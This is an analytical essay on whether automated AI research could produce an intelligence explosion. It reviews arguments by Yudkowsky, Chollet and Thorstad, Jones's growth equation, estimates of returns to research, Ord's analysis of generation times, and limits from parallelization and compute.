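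A proponent can reply that some of these scales are themselves logarithmic. Chess and Go ratings use the Elo system, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, so steady gains in rating are exponential gains in the odds. The choice of scale, a problem for Chalmers's argument, is therefore also a problem for the evidence against it. Thorstad invites defenders to name a measure of intelligence that grows exponentially. The obvious candidate now is METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can finish, but defenders would still have to show that it also tracks the ability to design better AI.

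### Yudkowsky on reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky notes that many people have questioned Good's "unquestionably", and treats the matter as an open problem about returns on investment. A system can use its thinking to get more computing power, faster processors or better algorithms, which let it think more. The problem is to work out how much additional thinking each round of this investment makes possible.

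He illustrates this with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, without claiming that AI would behave like uranium. Each neutron in the pile could split atoms that released more neutrons, and k was the average number of neutrons that resulted from each one. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Enrico Fermi's team raised k to 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons arrived late. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same k, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of the reaction therefore depended on the delay in each round as well as on k.

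Yudkowsky describes three possibilities for AI, each with the best argument he can give for it:

- **Fizzle (k below 1).** Many problems in computer science require exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance. If returns are logarithmic, an investment of one million units of work brings a gain of about 14 units. Investing those 14 as well adds only about a hundred-thousandth of a unit. Millions of machines as able as the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve little more than one, and life would go on much as before.
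- **Combustion (k slightly above 1).** The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades, and it is already full of intelligent agents who reinvest what they discover. Replacing some of them with machines gives no reason to expect a different pattern. Growth would speed up gradually, perhaps until the economy doubled every month to a year, and people would have some time to react.
- **Explosion (k well above 1, with little delay).** Agriculture, science and computers all brought large returns, but nobody could use those returns to enlarge human brains or speed up neurons. An AI could reinvest in its own equivalent of a brain, so its growth should be much steeper than human growth. It could also start with better software or rented computers, and would not have to wait for new chip factories.

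Yudkowsky defends the third case, and his main evidence comes from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If intelligence became exponentially harder to improve, he argues, the later step should have taken much longer. He calls this argument a great oversimplification of his full analysis.

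The evidence has weaknesses even if the dates are right. Natural selection did not become a better designer as brains grew, so the fossil record can show how hard brains were to improve, but not how much a better brain would help in designing the next one. The sample may also be misleading. Chalmers reports an argument from Carl Shulman and Bostrom that intelligence might evolve only with extraordinary luck, and that anyone able to ask the question would necessarily live where it had evolved. The steady progress in the fossil record could then be due to luck.

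Yudkowsky's claim about reinvestment is stronger. People have never used their discoveries to redesign their own brains, so the moderate growth of the world economy doesn't show what would happen if they could. But this also means that nobody has observed how large the returns would be, and they might be small. He accepts this uncertainty and proposes that each side write down the return curve it assumes, so that past observations could rule some of the curves out.

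### Chollet on civilisation and situation

Chollet's essay rejects the idea of a brain improving itself in isolation. In a summary quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he says that intelligence is situational, because a brain works as one part of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. The environment, rather than the brain, currently limits what people can do. Most human intelligence lies outside individual heads, in the tools and institutions that make up civilisation, which has long been improving itself. Mind Matters (2018) reports his view that this improvement is linear, as it is in science. If civilisation, the most powerful self-improving system known, has never undergone an intelligence explosion, he sees no reason to expect one from a machine that would be only one part of it.

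In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) draw a similar distinction between intelligence, which belongs to an individual, and "techne", the broader ability to solve problems with technology. Individual human intelligence has changed little, while technology has transformed what people can do.

Chollet had mocked the idea that intelligence is a kind of superpower. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky answers that this describes humans well from a chimpanzee's point of view. He argues that culture helps people only because their brains can absorb it. He adds that self-improvement isn't the only source of sudden gains, since programs had recently become much better at Go quickly without redesigning themselves.

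The claim that civilisation improves itself can also support the argument for an intelligence explosion. Civilisation has improved its tools, institutions and knowledge but left human brains almost unchanged, whereas Yudkowsky expects AI to be able to change the system that does its thinking. An AI can also have a culture. Chalmers, answering a different critic, points out that developers can put a system in a rich environment among other intelligent systems. Copies of a model already pass work to each other at AI companies.

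Chollet's argument that the environment is a bottleneck is stronger. AI research avoids most of the delays that slow experiments cause in biology, but its experiments need chips, so computing power may be the limit instead.

### Thorstad on the burden of proof

Thorstad disputes the claim that the intelligence of self-improving AI will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds human intelligence by orders of magnitude. He argues that this claim is extraordinary enough to start with a low probability, so its defenders need strong evidence for it, not just a demonstration that such growth is physically possible. Many quantities accelerate for a time and then level off. A famous 1960 model extrapolated the growth of the world's population, which it projected would become infinite by 2026. In 2019, the United Nations projected that population would level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

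Thorstad's main reason to expect diminishing returns from research done by AI is that good ideas become harder to find, like fish in a pond after the easiest have been caught. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad argues that using AI as the researcher would not remove the problem, because the difficulty comes from the ideas that remain rather than from the researcher.

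Some of his other points concern bottlenecks and physical limits. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process runs at most ten times faster. Yudkowsky answers that an intelligent agent, unlike a heap of uranium, will look for ways around an obstacle. The agent may not find one. Even then, a tenfold speed-up could count as an intelligence explosion by Chan and colleagues' definition, though it would fall far short of the claim Thorstad rejects.

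Proponents can also question the low starting probability. Ord describes work by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that the growth rates of population and the economy rose substantially over the last million years, roughly in proportion to the number of people alive. Growth has therefore accelerated before, and for a very long time. But as Thorstad points out, population growth eventually slowed, so the precedent makes an acceleration more plausible without showing how far it would go. Chalmers's version of the argument does not require endless growth. With gains of 10% per generation, the proportionality thesis only has to hold for about 49 generations.

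The most important reply is that an improving AI would increase the amount of research being done, even as ideas become harder to find. Thorstad's examples show that a fixed amount of research produces less over time, but better algorithms let a company run more copies of its AI researchers on the same chips. Thorstad acknowledges that several models of an intelligence explosion already include diminishing research productivity. In those models, progress speeds up if the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty of the problems, and fades if it doesn't.

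## Returns to research and the condition for acceleration

Many of those models build on an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Jones wanted to explain productivity growth in whole economies, and other researchers have since applied his equation to computer chips, farming, medicine and software. The equation contains one number for how much extra researchers speed up progress and another for how quickly ideas become harder to find. Comparing the two gives a condition for acceleration that researchers can try to check against data.

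### Jones's growth model

Applied to AI software, the equation is:

growth rate of A = θ × L^λ ÷ A^β

- A is the quality of the software, usually measured as algorithmic efficiency. Its growth rate is the percentage improvement per year.
- L is the amount of research labour.
- λ (lambda) is the effect of extra labour. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Economists usually expect it to be lower, because researchers duplicate each other's work and can't always split a problem between them.
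- β (beta) is the effect of past progress. If β is 0, software improves by the same percentage each year however good it already is. If β is positive, each further improvement is harder to find.
- θ is a constant that sets the scale.

The exponents are elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input while the other inputs stay the same. If λ is 0.5, adding 1% more researchers speeds up progress by about 0.5%, and doubling their number speeds it up by 41%. If β is 1, each doubling of software quality halves the rate at which the same number of researchers can improve it.

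With a fixed staff and a positive β, progress therefore slows, and a field has to keep adding researchers to hold it steady. When software improves by 1%, further progress becomes about β% harder, and the field needs β ÷ λ per cent more labour to make up for this. The inverse, λ ÷ β, is called the returns to research effort, or r. If r is 0.5, a field whose research labour grows by 10% a year can sustain improvements of 5% a year.

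### What changes when AI does the research

In Jones's model, researchers are people, and their number doesn't depend on the quality of the software. Chan and colleagues work out what happens once AI does all the research, leaving aside any limits from computing power or data.

If every software improvement goes into inference efficiency, each doubling lets the company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If they all go into training efficiency, the researchers become more capable instead. Chan and colleagues assume that doubling training efficiency is worth as much as doubling the number of researchers, though they call this potentially questionable. Under this assumption, research labour (L) is proportional to software quality (A) in both cases, so L = k × A, where k is a constant.

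Replacing L in Jones's equation gives:

growth rate of A = θ × (k × A)^λ ÷ A^β = c × A^(λ − β)

Here c combines the constants θ and k. Each doubling of software quality now has two effects. It doubles the research labour, which multiplies the speed of progress by 2^λ, and it makes ideas harder to find, which divides the speed by 2^β. This table shows three made-up cases:

| λ | β | r | Change in speed with each doubling of quality | Result |
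|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.74 ÷ 1.41 = 1.23 | Progress speeds up |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.41 ÷ 1.41 = 1 | Progress stays at the same speed |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.63 | 1.41 ÷ 1.74 = 0.81 | Progress slows down |

Progress speeds up only if λ is greater than β, that is, if r is above 1. Good's argument depends on this premise, but he did not state it. Thorstad's evidence on drugs and crops suggests that β is positive, but progress can still accelerate if β is smaller than λ.

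If r is below 1, progress slows but continues. In the last row of the table, each doubling takes 23% longer than the one before. The condition also doesn't determine how fast automated research would start. If millions of automated researchers replaced a few thousand people, the first improvements could come very quickly even with r below 1, and the pace would then decline.

Acceleration requires a higher r if AI automates only part of research. Cunningham and colleagues derive a more general condition: r times the percentage increase in research effort from a 1% improvement in software must exceed 1. In Chan and colleagues' derivation, full automation makes that percentage exactly 1. If AI did only some of the work, so that a 1% improvement in software raised research effort by 0.25%, r would have to be above 4.

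### Chan and colleagues' example

To see how quickly progress could accelerate, Chan and colleagues set λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01. These are averages of the central estimates for three areas of AI research made by Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). The calculation has five steps:

1. The difference between λ and β is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality makes progress 2^0.39, or about 1.31, times as fast.
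2. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before.
3. For progress to become ten times as fast, quality has to double about 8.5 times, because log₂(10) ÷ 0.39 is 8.5. Chan and colleagues round this up to 9.
4. The first doubling takes 4.5 months. This is a recent estimate of how long software improvements currently take to double training efficiency.
5. Nine doublings take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76), or about 17 months.

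| Doubling | Length in months | Months since the start | Speed at the end, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.3 times |
| 2nd | 3.4 | 7.9 | 1.7 times |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.6 | 2.3 times |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.1 | 3.9 times |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.1 | 6.6 times |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.3 | 11.4 times |

At ten times today's speed, a year's worth of progress would take about five weeks. The acceleration is gradual at first, and the first three doublings take well over half the time. At a constant pace, the nine doublings would have taken 40.5 months.

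If the pattern continued forever, it would reach a finite-time singularity after about 19 months. Chan and colleagues point out that r must eventually fall below 1 because computation has physical limits, but nobody knows how much progress is possible before then. By the end of the ninth doubling, software would be 512 times as efficient as at the start on the same chips, close to the 700-fold gain on GPT-2 over seven years.

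The starting speed is also uncertain. Chan and colleagues begin with today's pace, which human researchers achieve with AI assistance and a growing supply of chips. The starting speed could be higher with a much larger automated workforce, or lower if the supply of chips is fixed.

The value of λ, 1.40, is also surprising. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, but Chan and colleagues expect extra researchers to duplicate some of each other's work. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) cites an analysis of many earlier studies that found fairly strong diminishing returns to research effort, which would put λ below 1.

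The condition for acceleration depends on the ratio of λ to β, while the timing depends on the difference between them. If both numbers were half as large, r would still be 1.39, and progress would still accelerate. But progress would take about 32 months to become ten times as fast, and software would have to become about 130,000 times as efficient in that time, so progress would be much more likely to reach a limit first. The 17-month estimate is therefore less certain than the claim that progress would accelerate, which is itself uncertain.

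### Evidence from the wider economy

The best-known estimates of r come from outside AI. In 2020, Jones, Nicholas Bloom and two other economists studied whether ideas were getting harder to find in the US economy and in several industries. Assuming λ was 1, they estimated r at about 0.32 for the whole economy. At that value, each doubling of productivity requires between eight and nine times as much research effort as the one before. If r and λ were the same for AI software, each doubling of its quality would take more than four times as long as the previous one, even with AI doing all the research.

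Erdil and colleagues re-examined these data, in which US productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15% between 1948 and 2014. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a rough r of 0.27, and a more careful statistical method gave 0.25. However, they found only weak evidence that research effort had affected productivity. The two had risen together so closely that 67 years of data contained about as much information as three independent observations, which is too few to estimate λ and β separately. The low value of r may also be wrong if the measure of research effort is wrong.

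Returns to research are hard to measure. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light, but left it out because they couldn't count all the research behind it, which ranged from electric generators to LEDs. Their figures also differ in meaning from Chan and colleagues' r, because they measured research effort by spending, which pays for equipment as well as people, whereas the software loop adds labour while the stock of chips stays roughly the same. Chan and colleagues note that r is lower when only labour increases.

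### Evidence from software

The most detailed software data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Erdil and colleagues measured its progress by how much less computing it needed over the years to play at the same strength. They measured research effort by the number of tests its developers ran each day to check proposed changes. They estimated λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, which gives an r of 0.83. The margin of error is wide enough that r could be above 1.

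With these values, each doubling of quality would slow progress by only about 6%. After ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, progress would still be at 56% of its original speed. An r slightly below 1 therefore means a very gradual slowdown, unlike the values for the US economy.

Estimating r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of testing can be misleading. In the Stockfish data, efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, which gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the careful estimate. The method works well only when both quantities have grown steadily for a long time, or when λ is large.

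For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement over several years. They measured research effort by the number of people who had published papers on each subject:

| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, by the amount of practice needed | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
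| Programs that check whether logical conditions can all be true together | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming, used to find the best plan within fixed limits | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

All four central estimates are above 1, but each depends on a single measurement of progress and a prior assumption about which values were likely. With so little data, Erdil and colleagues could not test whether Jones's equation fits these fields. The highest estimate has an especially weak basis, because they inferred its two-year doubling time from Moore's law and a paper's statement that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware.

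Ho and Whitfill later estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. According to Chan and colleagues, the central values were between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals were 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21, so in two of the three fields the data are also consistent with slowing progress. Ho and Whitfill warn that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise.

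In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson find it plausible that software progress could keep accelerating after AI R&D is fully automated, even if hardware stayed the same. They also argue that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so the need to run them might hold progress back less than it seems to.

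The same few people wrote these papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Ho co-wrote both sets of estimates for AI fields, and Davidson is one of Chan and colleagues' co-authors. Whitfill also worked on Cunningham and colleagues' paper, which uses a lower value of about 1. It gets this value by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort, assuming that both triple each year.

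This result depends heavily on the estimate of efficiency growth. If research effort tripled each year, the lowest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues collected (1.5 times a year) would give an r of 0.37, and the highest (10 times) an r of 2.1. Their measure of research effort also includes growth in computing power for experiments. If r is 1 when both labour and computing power increase, it should be below 1 when only labour does. Automated research on a fixed stock of chips would then slow down, unless the AI researchers found ways to learn as much from fewer or smaller experiments.

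### Authors as a measure of research labour

Counting authors is a poor way to measure research labour. A narrow count of specialists leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose work helped, while a broad count includes people who contributed nothing. Both may miss company researchers who don't publish.

The choice of which researchers to count can decide whether r is above 1. Suppose that software in some field improves by 90% a year. If the number of specialists doubles each year, dividing the growth rates gives an r of 0.9. If we instead count a broader group that includes neighbouring fields, and that group grows by 60% a year, r is 1.5. Erdil and colleagues note that narrow counts often grow much faster when a field is new, because they start from a small base.

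Growth in the number of researchers could also be partly a result of the progress it is supposed to explain, since researchers may be drawn to fields that are already making rapid progress. Erdil and colleagues looked for a way to correct for this in the chess data but didn't find one. They say this problem could make the estimates too high or too low.

### Efficiency as a measure of capability

Existing estimates of r rely on training efficiency, and nobody knows how many extra researchers a gain in training efficiency is equivalent to. If doubling it produced a system equivalent to only 1.41 times as many researchers, instead of twice as many, research labour would grow with the square root of software quality, and progress would accelerate only if r were above 2. If the system were equivalent to 2.83 times as many researchers, an r above 0.67 would be enough.

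One reason to expect the more favourable case is that gains in ability could matter more than a headcount implies. Chan and colleagues suggest that even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one genius. Most estimates also leave out progress made after pre-training, such as better reinforcement learning and better software for using tools. Including it would make measured progress faster, which would raise r if research effort stayed the same. But the estimates would then also have to count the people and computing power responsible for that progress, so the overall effect is unclear.

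### Growth in computing power

The third weakness is probably the most serious, because it biases r upwards in the situation that matters. AI companies improved their methods while their compute was growing rapidly. Researchers normally estimate the contribution of better methods by subtracting the gain that extra training compute would have produced from the total gain in capability. This works only if the same methods would have helped just as much without the extra compute.

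Cunningham and colleagues consider it well established that they would not. Most progress in algorithms has favoured large models. The transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, brings large gains with a lot of training compute but relatively small gains with little.

They illustrate the problem with an extreme model in which better methods help only up to a level set by the available compute. Capability equals compute multiplied by the smaller of compute and the quality of the methods. If both start at 10, capability is 100. If both rise to 100, capability is 10,000. An observer who knew that compute had increased tenfold would credit better methods with the remaining tenfold gain. But if methods had improved to 100 while compute stayed at 10, capability would still be 100.

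Reality is unlikely to be this extreme, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest why the past may be a poor guide. Companies may have developed methods that suit large models because they expected to have more compute each year. If the supply of compute were fixed, human or AI researchers would have a reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do. The historical estimates would then understate what researchers could achieve. There are no existing data on how large this effect would be.

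Researchers have tested equations like Jones's mainly on fields that improve by a few per cent a year, so an estimate of r that is accurate at today's pace might not stay accurate as progress sped up. Chan and colleagues accept that the equations may not apply to an enormous automated workforce.

Better evidence would have to come from inside AI companies. Ho and Whitfill think that experiments are the best way to get it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could randomly give its research teams different amounts of labour and experimental compute, although this would be expensive. Varying AI labour instead of human labour would be cheaper. A company could spend even less by asking its research managers how much more progress they would make if it doubled only their researchers, only their compute, or both.

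## How steep the growth could be and what limits its speed

If r is above 1, automated research speeds up. In Chan and colleagues' example, the equation reaches infinity after about 19 months, while other equations speed up forever without ever reaching infinity. In a paper that Forethought published in August 2026, Ord finds that the difference depends mainly on how short one round of the feedback loop can become.

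Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. A model with a finite-time singularity can still describe part of the growth well, just as an exponential model describes the early growth of a population that later levels off. The important question in practice is how far and how fast capability would climb before the model stopped fitting.

### Why the usual equation reaches infinity

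With AI doing all the research, Jones's equation gives a percentage growth rate proportional to A^(λ − β). Multiplying by A gives the amount that software quality gains per month:

rate of change of A = c × A^p, where p = 1 + λ − β

Ord writes r for this exponent. It is a different quantity from the returns to research effort, although one is above 1 exactly when the other is. If p is 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes equally long. If p is above 1, each doubling takes 2^(1 − p) times as long as the one before. The 76% in Chan and colleagues' example comes from a p of 1.39. Doubling times that shrink by a constant fraction add up to a finite total, so the model reaches infinity on a definite date.

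The singularity occurs whenever p exceeds 1, even slightly. If p were 1.01, each doubling would take 99.3% as long as the last. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, the singularity would arrive after about 54 years.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calibrate a simulation to trends in AI progress. It reaches a singularity within six years if AI fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other sectors.

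### Growth between exponential and singular

Ord points out that the power A^p is a convenient choice, and that nothing forces the real relationship to take that form. Suppose instead that:

rate of change of A = c × A × log A

The percentage growth rate is now proportional to log A, so it rises without limit and growth eventually overtakes every exponential. But the rate rises much more slowly than it would if it were proportional to a power of A. If A starts at 2 and the first doubling takes a year, A is squared every year, going from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. This is called double exponential growth. The thousandth doubling is complete after about 10 years and the millionth after about 20, but A is finite at every date.

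A single test separates the cases. Let f(A) be the rate of change at level A. Gaining one more unit at that level takes about 1 ÷ f(A) months, so the time needed to climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity is:

t* = ∫ dA ÷ f(A), from A₀ to infinity

There is a singularity at t* if this integral is finite, and none if it is infinite. For c × A^p with p above 1, the integral is 1 ÷ (c × (p − 1) × A₀^(p − 1)), which is finite. For A × log A, the integral is infinite, though its running total grows very slowly. Squaring the logarithm makes the integral finite.

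Growth proportional to A × log A could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each contributed slightly more as the population grew, because they learned from each other. According to Ord, the futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this form in a 2003 exchange, partly because it avoided infinite knowledge in a finite world. But growth would easily depart from this form if researchers duplicated work or ideas became harder to find. Ord says this case would matter little if the feedback loop were continuous.

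### Generation time

The loop runs in rounds. An AI system helps make an improvement, and developers have to build it into the next system before that system can contribute more. Ord compares this with a microphone placed 30 metres from its loudspeaker. The sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the volume rises in steps. People barely notice steps that short, but a step in AI development can last months or years. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time.

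Suppose two systems both start at a capability of 10. The first gains 1 point per round, with the first round taking 6 months and each later round taking half as long as the one before. The second squares its capability each round, and every round takes 6 months.

| Round | Shrinking rounds: finished at month | Capability | Fixed rounds: finished at month | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 11 | 6 | 100 |
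| 2 | 9 | 12 | 12 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 13 | 18 | 100 million |
| 4 | 11.25 | 14 | 24 | 10,000 trillion |

The first system completes infinitely many rounds within 12 months, so its capability passes every finite level by then. The second system's capability is finite at every date, because it has completed only finitely many rounds and each has added a finite amount. Larger gains per round would make its curve steeper, but its capability would still be finite at every date.

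Ord's theorem is that capability reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite total and the gains add up without limit. The rounds therefore have to shorten fast enough. If the nth round lasts 6 ÷ n months, the rounds last 6, 3, 2, 1.5, 1.2 months and so on. Their lengths approach zero, but their total has no limit, so even enormous gains can't take capability to infinity by a finite date.

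The example also shows that a singularity can mean little in practice. By its 30th round, the first system would be completing a round in about three hundredths of a second, but its capability would have reached only 40, a level the second system would have passed at month 6. In any real loop, the rounds would stop getting shorter long before that point, so the second system, which has no singularity, would be more alarming.

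A falling doubling time is therefore weaker evidence of a coming singularity than it appears. The doubling time could fall because rounds are getting shorter or because each round achieves more, and only shorter rounds can lead to a singularity. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, continuing that pattern would never produce a singularity, though economists' models might suggest that it would. Ord adds that measurements over a limited period can't show whether growth will reach a singularity without strong assumptions about the equation, because the answer depends on behaviour at every level above the current one. He suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times.

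### Solomonoff's calculation

Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, had described a loop with shrinking rounds in 1985. His calculation, as Ord retells it, starts from the regular doubling of computing speed. Once AI systems can do the research behind each doubling, faster computers make the researchers faster too:

1. The first doubling of speed takes 2 years.
2. The researchers now work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 1 year.
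3. The one after that takes half a year, and so on.
4. The total is 2 + 1 + ½ + …, or 4 years, at which point speed becomes infinite.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist, later showed that speed didn't have to grow exponentially. The total time would still be finite if the nth generation of computers were n² times as fast as the first, though it would be infinite if that generation were only n times as fast.

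Solomonoff's version assumes that each doubling needs the same amount of thinking and nothing else. But Moore's law has needed more and more researchers and capital. Each doubling also requires making new chips, which faster thinking doesn't speed up by the same factor. His result is best read as showing what would happen if thinking were the only thing that took time.

### Training runs

Training may be the longest unavoidable wait in software research. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson, starts by assuming that training runs take about three months. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 forecast that the longest runs would probably stop getting longer by around 2027, though they would still be long.

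Davidson argues that retraining would slow acceleration without preventing it, because a company can use better algorithms to shorten training instead of making the model more capable. His central guess is that software must double about five times before research goes twice as fast. To halve the whole cycle, the company must also halve the training time, which takes a sixth doubling. Acceleration therefore takes about 20% longer. In an extreme case where one doubling would have been enough, retraining would require a second.

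His spreadsheet model gives longer delays. It begins when AI has just automated research and software is improving at roughly ten times its usual speed:

| Doublings needed for research to go twice as fast | Months to infinity without retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

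In the spreadsheet, automation arrives suddenly, while training runs are still long. The 20% estimate is based on gradual automation, with companies shortening their runs along the way. AI has taken over research tasks bit by bit so far, so the smaller delay may be more accurate, but only if training runs can keep getting shorter.

Davidson assumes that developers can spread training across enough chips to use the efficiency gains, and says that training could cause a much longer delay if they can't. Ord expects every kind of self-improvement loop to hit a minimum length. Designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades, while improving pre-training takes months. An agent can rewrite the software around its model in seconds, but the gains will probably soon run out if the model stays the same.

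In Chan and colleagues' 17-month example, software has to double in half a month by the ninth doubling. If a round still took at least three months, it would have to improve software about 64-fold to keep up. Some improvements can avoid this wait, such as running an existing model more efficiently or giving it better tools, but Davidson's note doesn't model these.

Without such shortcuts, growth could settle into a faster exponential. If each generation doubled software quality and the generation time fell from a year to a month, growth would speed up while that time was shrinking and then continue at about 4,000-fold a year, with no singularity. Ord thinks that even a constant tenfold speed-up could be dangerous.

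### Research in parallel

A company with millions of AI researchers might hope to shorten each round by dividing up the work. Jones's equation puts no limit on this speedup. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make progress ten times as fast, and ten thousand times as many make it a hundred times as fast. Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, rejects this assumption in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). Trammell's example is a factory that makes robots. No matter how many of today's engineers work on it, they can't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds.

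He adds a new quantity to the model, "parallelization technology", meaning the tools and methods that let researchers divide work, coordinate it and combine the results. Useful research effort is then limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the ability to use them at once. Three outcomes are possible after automation:

- If this ability improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual prediction holds.
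- If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technology itself, an explosion still happens, though more slowly.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

Researchers can't try every possible model at once, so they have to choose what to try next, and the results of earlier experiments help them choose. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion weights could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models. Storing them all would take a structure so large that light could not cross it in the age of the universe. Each experiment also contains calculations that must be done in sequence. More chips can't speed these up, although faster chips can.

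*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) reaches the same tenfold limit as Thorstad's bottleneck example. It treats about 90% of scientific work as routine and 10% as a chain of insights, each dependent on the last, and attributes the limit to the logic of discovery rather than to any weakness in AI. But a system that thinks faster could go through the same chain in less time, as Solomonoff's researchers do, until it has to wait for a result from a training run or a laboratory.

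In small experiments, *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) compared AI agents that build on their earlier attempts with agents that work separately from the same starting solutions. Some form of sequential work generally did better, although the best method varied with the task and model. The separate agents produced more varied ideas, which could help when the most obvious approach is wrong.

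In *AgentRxiv* (2025), three automated laboratories working in parallel wrote 120 papers and reached 79.8% accuracy, compared with 78.2% for a single laboratory that wrote 40. The parallel laboratories improved faster but cost three times as much ($280 against $92). The extra papers may have added so little because the laboratories duplicated each other's work, or because further gains were hard to find. Trammell warns that experiments have to separate these causes, and suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time.

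AIs doing research may also be easier to coordinate than people. Copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and results without years of training, so Trammell thinks automation could cause a large one-time increase in how many researchers can usefully work together. Each AI could also become more capable, which would help even if their number stayed the same. He thinks a technological explosion is still probable, and that its timing depends on a quantity hardly anyone has measured.

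### Ceilings on total improvement

Even with short rounds and well-coordinated researchers, improvements would eventually run out. Ord describes several possible ceilings. The most distant is the limit of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn some facts and couldn't predict every chaotic system. Other limits could come much earlier. The best possible neural network may be far less capable than the best possible program on the same computer, and the best silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows. Missing training data could also hold back particular skills. Growth would level off into an S-shaped curve near any of these ceilings, so an intelligence explosion could stop well short of the most capable system possible.

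A limit on one measure can also look like a singularity on another. If a system's average time between mistakes became infinite, it would have reached 100% reliability. METR's measure of task length behaves somewhat like this, so an infinite score would show perfect reliability on that kind of task but leave other abilities unknown. Similarly, unlimited computing efficiency might not help much with work that no program can score.

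Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, consider feedback loops that improve software, chips and chip production. They suggest that effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of the software that uses it, could rise by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) before reaching physical limits. The 512-fold gain in Chan and colleagues' example is less than three orders of magnitude. Software improvements alone could raise effective compute by less, because the stock of chips would stay fixed.

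Nobody has measured how much room software has to improve. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimated it by asking people how far efficiency could go beyond that of the human brain, and how large each improvement might be. In a discussion of the paper, one of the two researchers called the estimates "especially speculative". He accepted that the true uncertainty was much wider than the simulations allowed, which makes very large explosions more likely than the paper suggests.

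Even with a high ceiling, the speed of growth would depend on how long each round of improvement takes. Twenty orders of magnitude is about 66 doublings. In Chan and colleagues' example, where the doublings keep getting faster, all 66 would take about 19 months. If software could never double faster than once a month, they would take at least five and a half years.

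## Whether computing power, data or human work would hold the loop back

The condition that r must be above 1 assumes that a 1% improvement in software gives a company 1% more research effort. That holds if AI labour is the only thing research needs, but AI research also needs computing power for experiments, data to train on and, so far, people. If one of these stays scarce, each extra AI researcher adds less than the last, and the loop can fade even if r is well above 1.

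Whether a shortage of computing power or data would hold the loop back depends largely on how far plentiful labour can make up for it. Researchers with too few chips could choose their experiments more carefully and learn more from each one, but they would still have to run experiments to find out whether their ideas work.

### Easy and hard substitution

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how easily one input can replace another. A standard formula for combining inputs, the production function with constant elasticity of substitution, keeps σ the same whatever the mix. For AI research with two inputs it is:

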